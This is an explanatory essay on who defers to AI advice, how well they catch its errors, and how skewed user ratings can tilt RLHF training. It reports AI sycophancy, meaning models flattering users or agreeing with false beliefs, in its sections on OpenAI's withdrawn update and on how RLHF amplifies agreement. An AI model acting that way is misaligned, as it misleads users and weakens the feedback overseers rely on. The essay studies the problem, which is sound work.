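# Who Defers to AI Advice, Whether They Can Catch Its Errors, and What This Does to Human Oversight

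## What deferring to AI means and why oversight depends on who does it

Human oversight of AI means people check what AI systems produce, and correct or stop them when they go wrong. With chatbots, much of that checking falls to ordinary users and to paid reviewers, whose ratings developers collect. Suppose two people with colds each ask a chatbot whether they can take paracetamol tablets together with a cold remedy from the chemist. The chatbot confidently tells both that they can, because the two medicines do different jobs. This is wrong, because many cold remedies already contain paracetamol and taking both can lead to an overdose. One person reads the packet, sees the ingredient and presses thumbs down, while the other takes both medicines and presses thumbs up. The developer receives both ratings but can't tell from them which person checked.

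If most users behave like the one who pressed thumbs up, the bad answer looks like a good one. The broader worry for oversight is that the people who follow AI most readily may also be the worst at catching its errors, and may leave much of the feedback. They would then approve errors that an average person would have caught. This would be a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people observed differ systematically from the whole population.

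Besides ratings, developers rely on users to oversee AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement of one such agent, which assures users that "you're always in control" because the agent asks permission before consequential actions and users can interrupt it. Data & Society reply that overseeing agents is neither easy nor natural. Being able to interrupt an agent only helps users who can see that something has gone wrong.

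### Deferring, and how researchers measure it

To defer to an AI is to adopt its answer in place of one's own judgement. A heavy deferrer does this much more often than most people. Deferring is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and one can occur without the other. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that someone may have to rely on a system they hardly trust. A survey about trust therefore doesn't measure who follows wrong answers.

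Over-reliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. To observe either one, experimenters usually ask for a person's own answer, show the AI's answer, and then ask for a final decision. The scheme in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) has four outcomes (its name for under-reliance is "incorrect self-reliance"):

| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Person keeps the first answer | Person switches to the AI's answer |
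|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

The table has no row for cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because the final answer then doesn't show whether the person followed the AI. This gap matters for oversight because when both make the same mistake, the error goes uncaught and an experiment of this type records no over-reliance.

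Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build the same restriction into a formula. A person's reliance level is the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the person's own:

γ = Pr[final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ own answer]

They then distinguish reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, from discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes/no questions, and the AI is right on 80 of them. Someone who follows the AI on 80 questions picked at random will get about 68 right, 64 from following and 4 from refusing. Someone who follows it on exactly the 80 where it is right will get all 100. Both have a reliance level of 0.8. Someone who always follows the AI will get 80 right, which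 is better than refusing at random. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, similarly distinguishes sensitivity, how well a person tells right outputs from wrong ones, from threshold, how much doubt the person needs before rejecting one.

For numerical answers the usual measure is the weight of advice, or how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, give the formula:

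weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, an AI estimates 600 km, and the person settles on 450 km. The person has moved 50 km across a 200 km gap, so the weight is 50/200, or 0.25. Staying at 400 would give 0, and moving to 600 would give 1. The formula does not use the true distance, so a high weight can mean that the person followed accurate advice or inaccurate advice.

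Studies typically report a mean of about 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, which also cites Soll and Larrick's warning that such a mean can hide a mixture of strategies. The mean is 0.3 if ten people each move three tenths of the way toward the advice, but also if three people adopt it fully and seven ignore it. Only the second group includes people who defer heavily.

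The weight of advice comes from judge-advisor experiments in psychology. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* credits the set-up to Sniezek and Buckley. In it, a person, called the judge, makes a judgement after receiving advice from someone who is typically absent and unknown. The advisor can also be an algorithm.

The idea of automation bias, the tendency to miss a machine's errors by accepting its output without enough checking, comes from aviation. As cockpit computers took over route calculation and fault detection, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, studied whether airline-type pilots were relying on automated cues instead of looking at the evidence. *Automation*, Skitka's 1990s report to NASA, describes two kinds of resulting error. In an omission error, people overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In a commission error, they follow a wrong instruction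 without checking it or despite contrary evidence in front of them. Both occurred in a flight-like computer task with students. Those with an automated aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to flag, while those without an aid missed 0.2.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of automation bias, distinguishes between a weak and a strong form, and the paracetamol case fits this distinction. A user who never turns the packet over shows the weak form, because they did not look at contrary evidence within easy reach. A user who reads "paracetamol" on the packet but takes both medicines anyway, because they trust the chatbot, shows the strong form. Telling people to check might help with the weak form, but it's less clear what would help with the strong one.

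Chatbots are in some ways harder to check than a cockpit gauge. Their answers can be partly right, as Ibrahim and colleagues observe, and fabricated content reads as fluently as fact. Many chatbots are also sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes their answers less accurate.

### From a rating to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next words in a very large body of text. This makes it fluent, but it also tends to reproduce whatever is harmful or biased in that text. Developers then commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce answers that people rate highly. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out its simplest form in four steps:

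1. Raters, people whom the developer pays to compare or grade answers, rank several answers by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. If more than one rater judged the same answers, the developer combines their verdicts, for example by majority.
3. The developer uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model (or preference model), which can give any answer a score that predicts how well people would rate it.
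4. The developer adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

A small number of human mistakes can affect many answers through the reward model. Raters see only a sample of answers, but the reward model scores the answers the language model later produces in training. If raters regularly preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model would probably learn to score confident answers higher.

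Ordinary users also supply ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two uses for the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company checks them when it tests a candidate model on a small number of users before launch. It also added them as a reward signal in training for an April 2025 update, which it began to withdraw within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states in its account of Claude Sonnet 5.5 that the training data may include user data from feedback or bug reports.

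Human ratings are one input among several, though. OpenAI's earlier notice about the same update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), describes starting from written principles, which the company calls its Model Spec, and then adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other reward signals measure whether an answer is correct and safe. Developers also have AI models grade answers, often against similar written principles. Badly skewed user feedback may therefore not skew the model badly. The effect depends largely on how heavily the developer weights that feedback, and developers seldom publish those weights.

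Whether deference is a problem also depends on what the rating is for. In Coyne's account, a rater may extend the designers' own views to cases they had no time to judge, supply evidence about some fact, or exercise a kind of authority as a representative of the public. Deference is a concern when ratings serve as evidence. For example, a rater who cannot tell whether two medicines are safe together provides poor evidence on that question. But if raters are asked which of two poems people prefer, those who defer heavily have no error to miss, and excluding them would only make the pool less representative.

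### Four links that can each fail

The claim that heavy deferrers spoil the feedback joins four separate claims about people.

Oversight depends first on who uses AI. If sceptics stay away, the remaining users will already be inclined to defer. But keen users might instead be skilled professionals who spot more errors than the public would, which would make their feedback better than average.

Frequent users of AI do not necessarily defer to it, since a programmer can ask for code all day and still test every line.

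Frequently following AI also does not show that a person is bad at telling right output from wrong. Someone who mostly asks about subjects they know, and rejects the occasional bad answer, will have a high reliance level and good judgement. The claim holds only if heavy deferrers are worse than others at telling right output from wrong on the questions they actually ask.

Lastly, people who defer heavily distort the developer's feedback data only if they rate answers often enough to affect it. A user who believes a wrong answer and closes the window may be harmed, but adds no rating. The opposite could happen if people who catch an error are annoyed enough to press thumbs down while the satisfied majority press nothing. The feedback would then show errors being caught more often than the average user catches them.

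Even if all four averages were true, they would not be enough, because the people who defer heavily, judge badly and leave ratings also have to be largely the same people.

### Rival expectations about who defers

One would expect people who know little about a subject to defer to AI most, since they have little to weigh against its answer. Bailey and colleagues cite experiments in which participants took more advice when they reported knowing little or when the decision was difficult. However, participants were rating their own knowledge, which people can misjudge. Ibrahim and colleagues write that people with a low "need for cognition", roughly a taste for effortful thinking, are also more likely to over-rely on AI.

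If the least able people overestimate their ability, they may defer to AI less rather than more. In the Dunning-Kruger effect, people who are less competent at a task also struggle more to estimate how well they do it. On that basis, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) predicted that people who overrate themselves would rely less on AI, even when it is more capable than they are. Weak reviewers would then typically err by rejecting good answers. Apparent ability does not always protect against deferring either. Monash University's *AI blind spot* describes a study in which teachers with postgraduate qualifications were among the least likely to challenge a harsh AI-generated grade.

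There is also an argument that less able people are right to defer. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets it out under the name philosophers give it, the track-record argument. If a source is reliably more accurate than you are, you will form more true beliefs by relying on its verdicts alone than by combining them with your own reasons, because your judgement is weaker. In the example of the 100 disputed questions, always following the advice gives 80 right answers, while refusing it at random gives 68. Skitka's students also responded correctly more often overall with the imperfect aid than without it, about 89 times out of 100 compared with 84.

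Lange does not accept the argument in full. AI systems are opaque and give no sign of uncertainty when they fail, and their record of success can lead users to assume that the AI has already considered whatever they know themselves. Lange argues instead that users should defer by default but hold back when the question lies outside the domain where developers have validated the system, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when they have reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider. The ingredient list on the packet could be one such reason. But recognising these cases takes judgement, which less able users are short of.

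A user can be right to defer to the AI and still not be a useful reviewer. Someone who always follows the AI on those 100 questions gets 80 right, but also approves all 20 of its errors. Because they approve every answer, the developer can't use their thumbs up to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

Other researchers put more weight on circumstances than on the person. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reports automation bias in both novices and experts, and attributes it to personal, situational and machine-related characteristics acting together. Drawing on earlier reviews, Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025) lists time pressure and mental overload as causes, and adds that people are more likely to trust an output too much when it is harder to verify. If this is right, how much a person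 defers varies with their circumstances. The same doctor may check answers carefully in the morning and accept them unchecked at the end of a night shift. If so, a developer would gain more from giving reviewers time than from choosing different reviewers.

The meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues seems to support the same conclusion, since the judges' age and gender did not affect how much weight they gave advice, while information about the advisor's quality did. But age and gender don't measure ability, and the experiments probably cover only a narrow range of it. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, who probably differ less from one another than they do from experts.

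## Models of how the mix of users changes what feedback teaches

A developer who collects ratings sees which answers people accepted and which they rejected, but not why. Signal detection theory offers a way to work back from the verdicts to the reviewer, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to oversight of AI. A reviewer's verdict can turn out in four ways:

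| AI's answer | Reviewer rejects it | Reviewer accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Hit | Miss |
| Right | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

Picture each answer as causing the reviewer some amount of doubt. Wrong answers cause more doubt on average, but the two ranges overlap, so some right answers look worse than some wrong ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. At d′ = 0, wrong answers look exactly like right ones. The reviewer rejects answers above their threshold. Researchers estimate sensitivity from the share of wrong answers a person rejects (the hit rate) and the share of right answers they reject (the false-alarm rate):

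d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

### Two reasons for missing the same errors

Suppose a pharmacist and a layperson both check a chatbot's answers about medicines, and both miss 80% of its errors. The pharmacist often has some doubt but is busy and objects only to glaring mistakes. The layperson can hardly tell good answers from bad and accepts most of them. The figures below are invented, and the last column is calculated from the formula.

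| Reviewer | d′ | Misses now | False alarms now | False alarms if misses fall to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 2.0 | 80% | 0.2% | 12% |
| Layperson | 0.2 | 80% | 15% | 74% |

Telling the pharmacist to be stricter works well. It barely helps the layperson, who would have to reject about three quarters of the right answers to catch most of the wrong ones. The layperson needs something that makes errors easier to see, such as training or a source to check against. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, likewise distinguishes between whether warning signs are accessible and whether the reviewer can notice them.

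An overall accuracy score does not show which remedy a reviewer needs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) showed this with language models as the reviewers. Five models judged restaurant recommendations, with varying amounts of detail about the checks supposedly behind each one. The models caught nearly every planted error at every level of detail, but the most susceptible one wrongly rejected 58% of the correct recommendations when it saw no account of the checks, and up to 96% as the accounts grew more detailed. It became more suspicious without getting better at spotting errors. People may react differently to the same material, but the same calculation can be used to distinguish suspicion from skill.

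### When following the AI every time is rational

By the track-record argument, a lenient threshold need not be a mistake. Take someone who gets half of a set of yes/no questions right, and whose adviser is an AI that gets 90% right. They have no way of telling which of its answers are wrong. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give an equation for the accuracy of a person with an AI adviser, on the assumptions that the two err independently and that the person never abandons an answer the AI agrees with. If this person follows the AI on a share q of their disagreements, three kinds of case end in a right answer:

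- Both are right from the start: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.
- The person is right, the AI is wrong and the person holds firm: 0.5 × 0.1 × (1 − q).
- The person is wrong, the AI is right and the person switches: 0.5 × 0.9 × q.

These add up to 0.5 + 0.4q. Someone who never follows the AI is right 50% of the time, someone who follows it half the time is right 70% of the time, and someone who always follows it is right 90% of the time. Always following is the best strategy for someone who cannot tell the cases apart. Guo and colleagues use the same idea as a baseline, in which a rational person with no information about individual cases always relies on either their own judgment or the AI's, whichever scores better overall.

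So low ability and heavy deferring could be linked even in a population of sensible people, none of them gullible or lazy. Those who always follow the AI still provide no check on it.

Skilled people face the same pressure. If the AI is right nine times in ten, a doubtful answer is still more likely right than wrong, unless that much doubt is at least nine times as common with wrong answers as with right ones. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) reaches a similar result for alarm systems, where the best threshold shifts towards whatever the system has indicated. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, if the pharmacist with a d′ of 2 wants to be right as often as possible, the best threshold catches only 46% of the errors. If the AI improves to 99% accuracy, that falls to about 10%. The layperson should reject almost nothing in either case. A more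 accurate AI can therefore lead sensible users to catch a smaller share of its errors, even though their skill stays the same. High stakes have the opposite effect, since someone who fears a wrong dose much more than a needless trip to the doctor should reject answers on less doubt.

Real people don't seem to follow this logic closely. In one dataset that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, which is close to the example above. They would have done better by taking more of the AI's advice. Across five datasets, Berger and colleagues also found no systematic difference between strong and weak performers in how readily they accepted advice in general. The rational argument shows only that weak reviewers could defer more without being biased, not that they do.

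### The gap between the average user and the average rating

How far the feedback departs from the average user depends on who leaves it. Let v be the number of ratings a user leaves on wrong answers, and m the share of those errors the user misses. The miss rate in the developer's data is all the missed errors divided by all the ratings, or mean(v × m) / mean(v). The covariance of v and m is mean(v × m) − mean(v) × mean(m), which is positive when people who rate more also miss more. Substituting one into the other gives:

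miss rate in the feedback = average miss rate + Cov(v, m) / average v

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the users miss 30% of errors and each rate 10 answers containing errors, while the other half miss 80% and each rate 40. The average user misses 55%. For every pair of users, one from each half, the developer receives 50 ratings, of which 3 + 32 = 35 approve an error, so the miss rate in the feedback is 70%. In the formula, the covariance is 3.75 and the average volume is 25, and dividing the first by the second gives the extra 15 points. If everyone left the same number of ratings, the miss rate in the feedback would match the average user's. If the careful half left 40 ratings each and the others 10, it would be only 40%, and the feedback would overstate how well users catch errors.

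The extra term also equals the product of three numbers: the correlation between volume and misses, the standard deviation of the miss rates, and the standard deviation of the volumes divided by their mean. In the example, that is 1 × 0.25 × 0.6, or 15 points. A perfect correlation is unrealistic, but volumes can be far more uneven than 10 against 40. If a small minority leaves most of the ratings, so that the standard deviation of the volumes is three times their mean, a correlation of only 0.2 adds the same 15 points.

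Users also choose which answers to rate. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) studies signals such as whether a user copies an answer. It points out that the lack of a signal does not mean the user disliked the answer, and that the chance of a signal varies with the kind of conversation. People copy satisfying answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from a casual chat. Selective feedback can distort even one person's ratings. Someone who catches 70% of errors, but rates 20% of the answers they like and only 10% of those they reject, will appear in their ratings to miss 46% of errors when they actually miss 30%.

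A 15-point difference in approval can change which behaviour training rewards. Suppose a model does not know an answer and can either make up a confident wrong one or write "I am not sure", which users approve 60% of the time. The average person approves the confident error 55% of the time, so training on a representative mix of users would reward the honest answer. If the error's approval rate in the actual feedback is 70%, training rewards the error instead. This example assumes that heavy deferrers and other users approve "I am not sure" equally often. If heavy deferrers approve it less often, the error's lead in the feedback grows. That is plausible, since *compar:IA* (2026), on a French government site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, warns that confident answers may beat cautious ones of similar quality.

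The flip applies to fewer cases than it first appears, however, because a model's guess usually has some chance of being right. If users approve every right answer and miss 55% of wrong ones, as the average person does, a guess earns more than 60% approval once its chance of being right exceeds one in nine. Selection therefore changes the outcome only for guesses less likely to be right than that. For all the others, a representative set of users would reward bluffing too.

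### How optimisation enlarges a small tilt

A few points of approval matter more because training does not pass them on unchanged. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) describes the rater's identity as "hidden context", meaning it influences the ratings but is not an input to the reward model. The reward model therefore gives each answer a single score, however much the raters disagree. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that in an idealised case these scores rank answers as a Borda count would, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often voters prefer it to a randomly drawn rival. When ordinary users supply the comparisons, someone who submits 40 of them in effect has 40 votes.

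Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens next. They consider a question that contains a false belief, for instance that antibiotics cure colds. Each possible answer either agrees with the belief or corrects it. Idealised training changes the probability of each answer according to its reward:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

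Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes agreement more common exactly when the average of e^(β × reward) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones, where β is how hard the developer optimises. When β is small, the condition is that agreeing answers have the higher average reward, and they call the difference the mean reward gap. This kind of training only reweights answers the model already gives, so a model that almost never agreed with the false belief would barely change.

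They then trace the gap back to the ratings. It can come only from mixed pairs, where the rater chooses between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Their bias statistic is the average, over all mixed pairs, of the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. These log-odds are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly, the reward gap is positive if and only if the bias statistic is. If it can't, the statistic has to exceed a margin for the reward model's error before a positive gap is certain.

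The statistic averages log-odds, so one lopsided pair can outweigh many close ones. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in each of nine mixed pairs, but in a tenth pair that answer is so bad that only 2% choose it. The nine pairs contribute about 0.2 each and the tenth about −3.9. The average is therefore negative, and gentle optimisation would make the model less sycophantic, even though most raters preferred the agreeing answer in most pairs.

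The mix of users changes the percentage of ratings that favour agreement. Suppose that, of the two groups who leave 10 and 40 ratings, the first prefers the agreeing answer 30% of the time and the second 60%. The average person prefers it 45% of the time, but the ratings favour it 54% of the time. Suppose also that the model starts by agreeing in half its answers, that all agreeing answers get one reward and all correcting answers another, and that β is 10. Training on the average person's preferences would cut agreement to about 12%, while training on the ratings would raise it to about 83%. The selection effect is only nine points, but it reverses the direction of training because it moves the preference for agreement from below 50% to above it. This happens only when opinion is fairly evenly divided. If the average person preferred agreement 20% of the time, a nine-point shift would leave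 the direction unchanged.

Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken suggestion. For roughly 30–40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the suggestion scored higher on average than answers that corrected it. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more answers to choose from, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others, so optimisation favoured correction on most of the prompts.

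The proofs assume unlimited ratings and exact optimisation. Real reward models may make the problem worse before optimisation starts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that in a sample of training data, people chose an answer with jargon over one without it 54.4% of the time, and that reward models often come to rely too heavily on such features. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models favoured one answer about as decisively when raters were divided as when they agreed. However, strong optimisation can reverse the direction that the average gap predicts, because a few answers with extreme rewards come to dominate.

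Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training on users' ratings of their own chats produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from independent raters, such as paid ones. They reason that a rater who shares the questioner's misconception will tend to prefer the answer that confirms it, and users who rate their own chats always share the misconception because they are the questioners.

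### Why records of behaviour may not reveal the bias

A developer might hope to find the uncritical users by studying what they do. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a limit on this. In their model a user repeatedly picks among several options, notes whether each choice succeeded, and increasingly picks whatever seems to work. A biased user misreads some outcomes. If an option truly succeeds with probability μ, and the user sees a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v, the success rate they experience is:

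uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose an assistant is right 60% of the time, and its user recognises every right answer but mistakes half the errors for right answers. The assistant will seem right 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 80% of the time, so this user will behave exactly like one who catches every error and whose assistant is right 80% of the time. Biechy and colleagues show that the two users produce identical patterns of choices however long they are observed, so no method that uses only the choices can tell them apart better than guessing. In simulations, their classifiers were right 50% of the time. Thumbs-up ratings have the same problem, because an 80% approval rate could come from a good assistant with careful users or a mediocre one with careless users.

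The equivalence holds only because the two users are in different settings. An observer in the simulations who also saw the true outcomes could tell them apart, and a developer who knows the right answers to some of the rated questions could measure misses directly. The proof also covers only a fixed rate of misreading. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether passive records are enough to reveal confirmation bias, in which people discount failures more the surer they are. They show that deliberately making a favoured option fail repeatedly does reveal this bias, because an unbiased user gives up on the option and a biased one persists. This test took at least 16 rounds in simulation, which they consider far too disruptive for real users.

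Recording who left each rating recovers some of the lost information. Halpern and colleagues describe this for preferences. With one comparison per person, an indifferent population looks the same as an evenly split one, but two comparisons per person can, under certain conditions, tell them apart. Repeated observations can also distinguish populations with the same average miss rate. If everyone misses 55% of errors, about 30% of people will miss both of two errors. If half miss 30% and half miss 80%, about 37% will.

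### Mistakes that averaging does not remove

When developers collect many ratings, individual mistakes cancel out if they are independent and have no common direction. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, review models that give each rater a reliability score. In these models, an unreliable rater's choices are closer to a coin toss. Adding many unreliable raters weakens the preference for the better answer but does not reverse it, and collecting more ratings makes up for the loss.

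Majority voting can make mistakes more common when reviewers tend to err in the same direction. If three independent reviewers each miss 30% of errors, a majority vote among them misses about 22%, and adding more reviewers brings that figure towards zero. If each misses 80%, the majority misses about 90%, and adding more reviewers pushes that figure towards 100%. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent training pipelines reduce disagreement to a majority verdict.

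*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives a simple formula for the bias that remains however many ratings are collected. The paper studies raters under sustained strain, but the formula applies to any shared influence. If the influence affects a fraction f of the ratings and changes the chance of preferring a certain type of answer by δ, the pooled preference shifts by f × δ. For example, if 20% of ratings shift by 15 percentage points, the pooled preference shifts by 3 points.

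Correlation between raters is a separate problem, because it makes a large sample behave like a small one. For raters in groups of n, the standard correction is to divide the number of raters by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how alike the verdicts within a group are. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with ρ = 0.1 provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is a guess, because nobody has measured ρ among people who rate AI answers.

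People who defer heavily to a chatbot are unusually likely to share mistakes, because they all adopt its errors, whereas people who work out answers separately may go wrong in different places. Some overlap would probably remain even if nobody copied the chatbot. Berger and colleagues took cases where one person and an AI had disagreed, and added the verdict of a second person who had not seen the AI's answer. The second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but disagreed with it only 47% of the time when it was wrong. The AI's errors tended to fall on questions that people also found hard.

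## Advice experiments: who follows AI when it is wrong

People in advice experiments usually err by taking too little advice. Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 participants. On average, participants moved their answers 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Moving halfway towards an equally good adviser's answer would have served them better. Psychologists call this shortfall egocentric discounting.

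Discounting advice does little harm when the adviser is about as accurate as the judge, but it does much more when the adviser is far better, such as an AI on a task it does well. Suppose a judge and an adviser make independent errors of the same typical size. If the judge moves halfway towards the advice, the expected squared error falls to 50% of what it was, and if the judge moves only 30% of the way, it falls to 58%. But if the adviser's expected squared error is a quarter of the judge's, the judge does best by moving 80% of the way, which cuts the error to 20% of what it was. Moving 30% of the way cuts it only to 51%.

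People seem to discount advice more when they are confident or have expertise. Pairs who judge together, for example, give advice less weight than individuals do, apparently because they are more confident. *Knowing About Knowing* cites work by Logg and colleagues suggesting that experts discount an algorithm's advice more than laypeople do. *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) cites other studies in which experts relied less on algorithms than on people without expertise. So novices may well defer to AI more than experts do.

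People without expertise discount AI advice less than they discount each other's. Fu and Hanaki asked students to estimate how much of a news article came from a person and how much from GPT-2, an early language model. Each student then saw an estimate from ChatGPT or from another student, and could revise their own. Students gave ChatGPT's estimates more weight than other students', and their accuracy improved mainly when the advice was good and they used it. When the advice was far from a student's own estimate, the student was more likely to use it at all, but moved a smaller fraction of the way towards it.

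The students saw the advice whether they wanted it or not. Chatbot users choose whether to ask for advice, so those who receive wrong advice are partly self-selected.

### Reasoning puzzles with an assistant that is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let participants choose whether to consult an AI and randomly varied whether its answers were right. Their three experiments and a small online replication involved 1,372 people. Each person attempted seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly and the right one takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

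In the first experiment, 359 people solved puzzles in a university laboratory. The 121 who worked alone got 45.8% right. The other 238 could consult a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation in both cases. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. Including the puzzles on which they didn't consult it, they got 71.0% right when the assistant was set to give the correct answer and 31.5% right when it was set to give the wrong one.

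When participants in this experiment consulted the assistant and its answer was wrong, they adopted that answer 79.8% of the time. Across all the experiments, people adopted the wrong answer in 73.2% of such cases, rejected it and solved the puzzle in 19.7%, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1%.

Shaw and Nave call the 73.2% "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. But participants didn't give their own answer before consulting the assistant, so the data don't show how closely they scrutinized its output. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents and then read the same answer from the assistant would count as having surrendered. Such cases were probably common, since people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong.

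Because chance determined when the assistant was wrong, it is possible to estimate how often it cost people a right answer. A wrong assistant lowered accuracy by 14.3 points over all puzzles, although participants consulted it on only 52.8% of them. If having the assistant made no difference on the puzzles where nobody consulted it, the whole loss comes from the others:

14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 points

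Out of every 100 times people consulted a wrong assistant, they adopted its answer about 80 times, but in only about 27 of those 80 did they lose an answer they would otherwise have got right. In the other 53 or so, they would probably have been wrong anyway. By the same calculation, a correct assistant produced a gain of 46 points. Overall, participants with the assistant got about 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% for those working alone, so deferring helped slightly even though the assistant was wrong half the time.

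Participants with the assistant were also more confident in their answers, averaging 77% compared with 65% for those without it. Those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

Press accounts have mostly repeated one number. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* says that Shaw and Nave's participants accepted incorrect AI answers 80% of the time. It omits that this figure covers only the puzzles on which participants chose to consult the AI. Across all the puzzles in that experiment where the assistant was wrong, participants consulted it and adopted its answer about 42% of the time (0.528 × 0.798). The article also omits which participants adopted the wrong answers, which matters more for oversight.

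### Who consulted the assistant, and who followed it

In the second experiment, all 485 participants could use the assistant on every puzzle but one, and about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Shaw and Nave compared participants who consulted it at least twice with those who consulted it once or never, here called abstainers.

| Average score | Frequent users (315 people) | Abstainers (170 people) |
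|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 4.44 | 3.45 |
| Need for cognition (taste for effortful thinking) | 3.36 | 3.57 |
| Fluid intelligence (a two-minute test with 13 questions) | 6.12 | 6.16 |

The frequent users trusted AI more and had a slightly lower need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking), but they scored just as well on the intelligence measure. Shaw and Nave's significance tests have about 2,400 degrees of freedom, which suggests that they counted each puzzle, rather than each person, as a separate observation. That makes the results look more certain than they are. The difference in trust is large enough to remain significant after a correction, but the difference in need for cognition is small, and its link with use was not significant in a separate regression. A rough recalculation for 485 people is compatible with a true difference in intelligence scores of only up to about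 a third of a question in either direction.

In this setting, abstainers were more sceptical than the other participants but not significantly better at the reasoning puzzles. Without a time limit, they got 51.5% right, compared with 46.9% for participants in general on the one puzzle they did without the assistant. With the limit, the figures were 34.0% and 32.6%.

Frequent users did far worse when the assistant was wrong, getting only 20.4% of answers right even without a time limit. Shaw and Nave's plot also shows accuracy falling steeply with frequency of use when the assistant is wrong. But we can infer little about anyone's judgement from this, because people who don't consult the assistant can't be misled by it. Even if everyone were equally able to spot errors, those who consulted it more would have got more answers wrong.

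A fairer test includes only cases where people consulted the assistant and it was wrong. In the pooled data, each additional standard deviation of trust in AI multiplied the odds of adopting the wrong answer, rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle, by about 4.4. People with higher fluid intelligence or need for cognition (the inclination to think hard) caught more errors. Each additional standard deviation multiplied the odds of adopting the wrong answer by 0.37 for fluid intelligence and 0.46 for need for cognition.

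The separate experiments gave consistent results for trust, but less consistent ones for intelligence and need for cognition. In the first, more intelligent participants were less likely to adopt wrong answers. Participants with a higher need for cognition consulted the AI less often, but when they did, they were not reliably better at resisting its wrong answers. In the second, neither trait predicted who followed the AI, but the model Shaw and Nave report for that experiment seems to cover right and wrong advice together. An intelligent participant who followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong would look average in that model, so this result doesn't really contradict the others.

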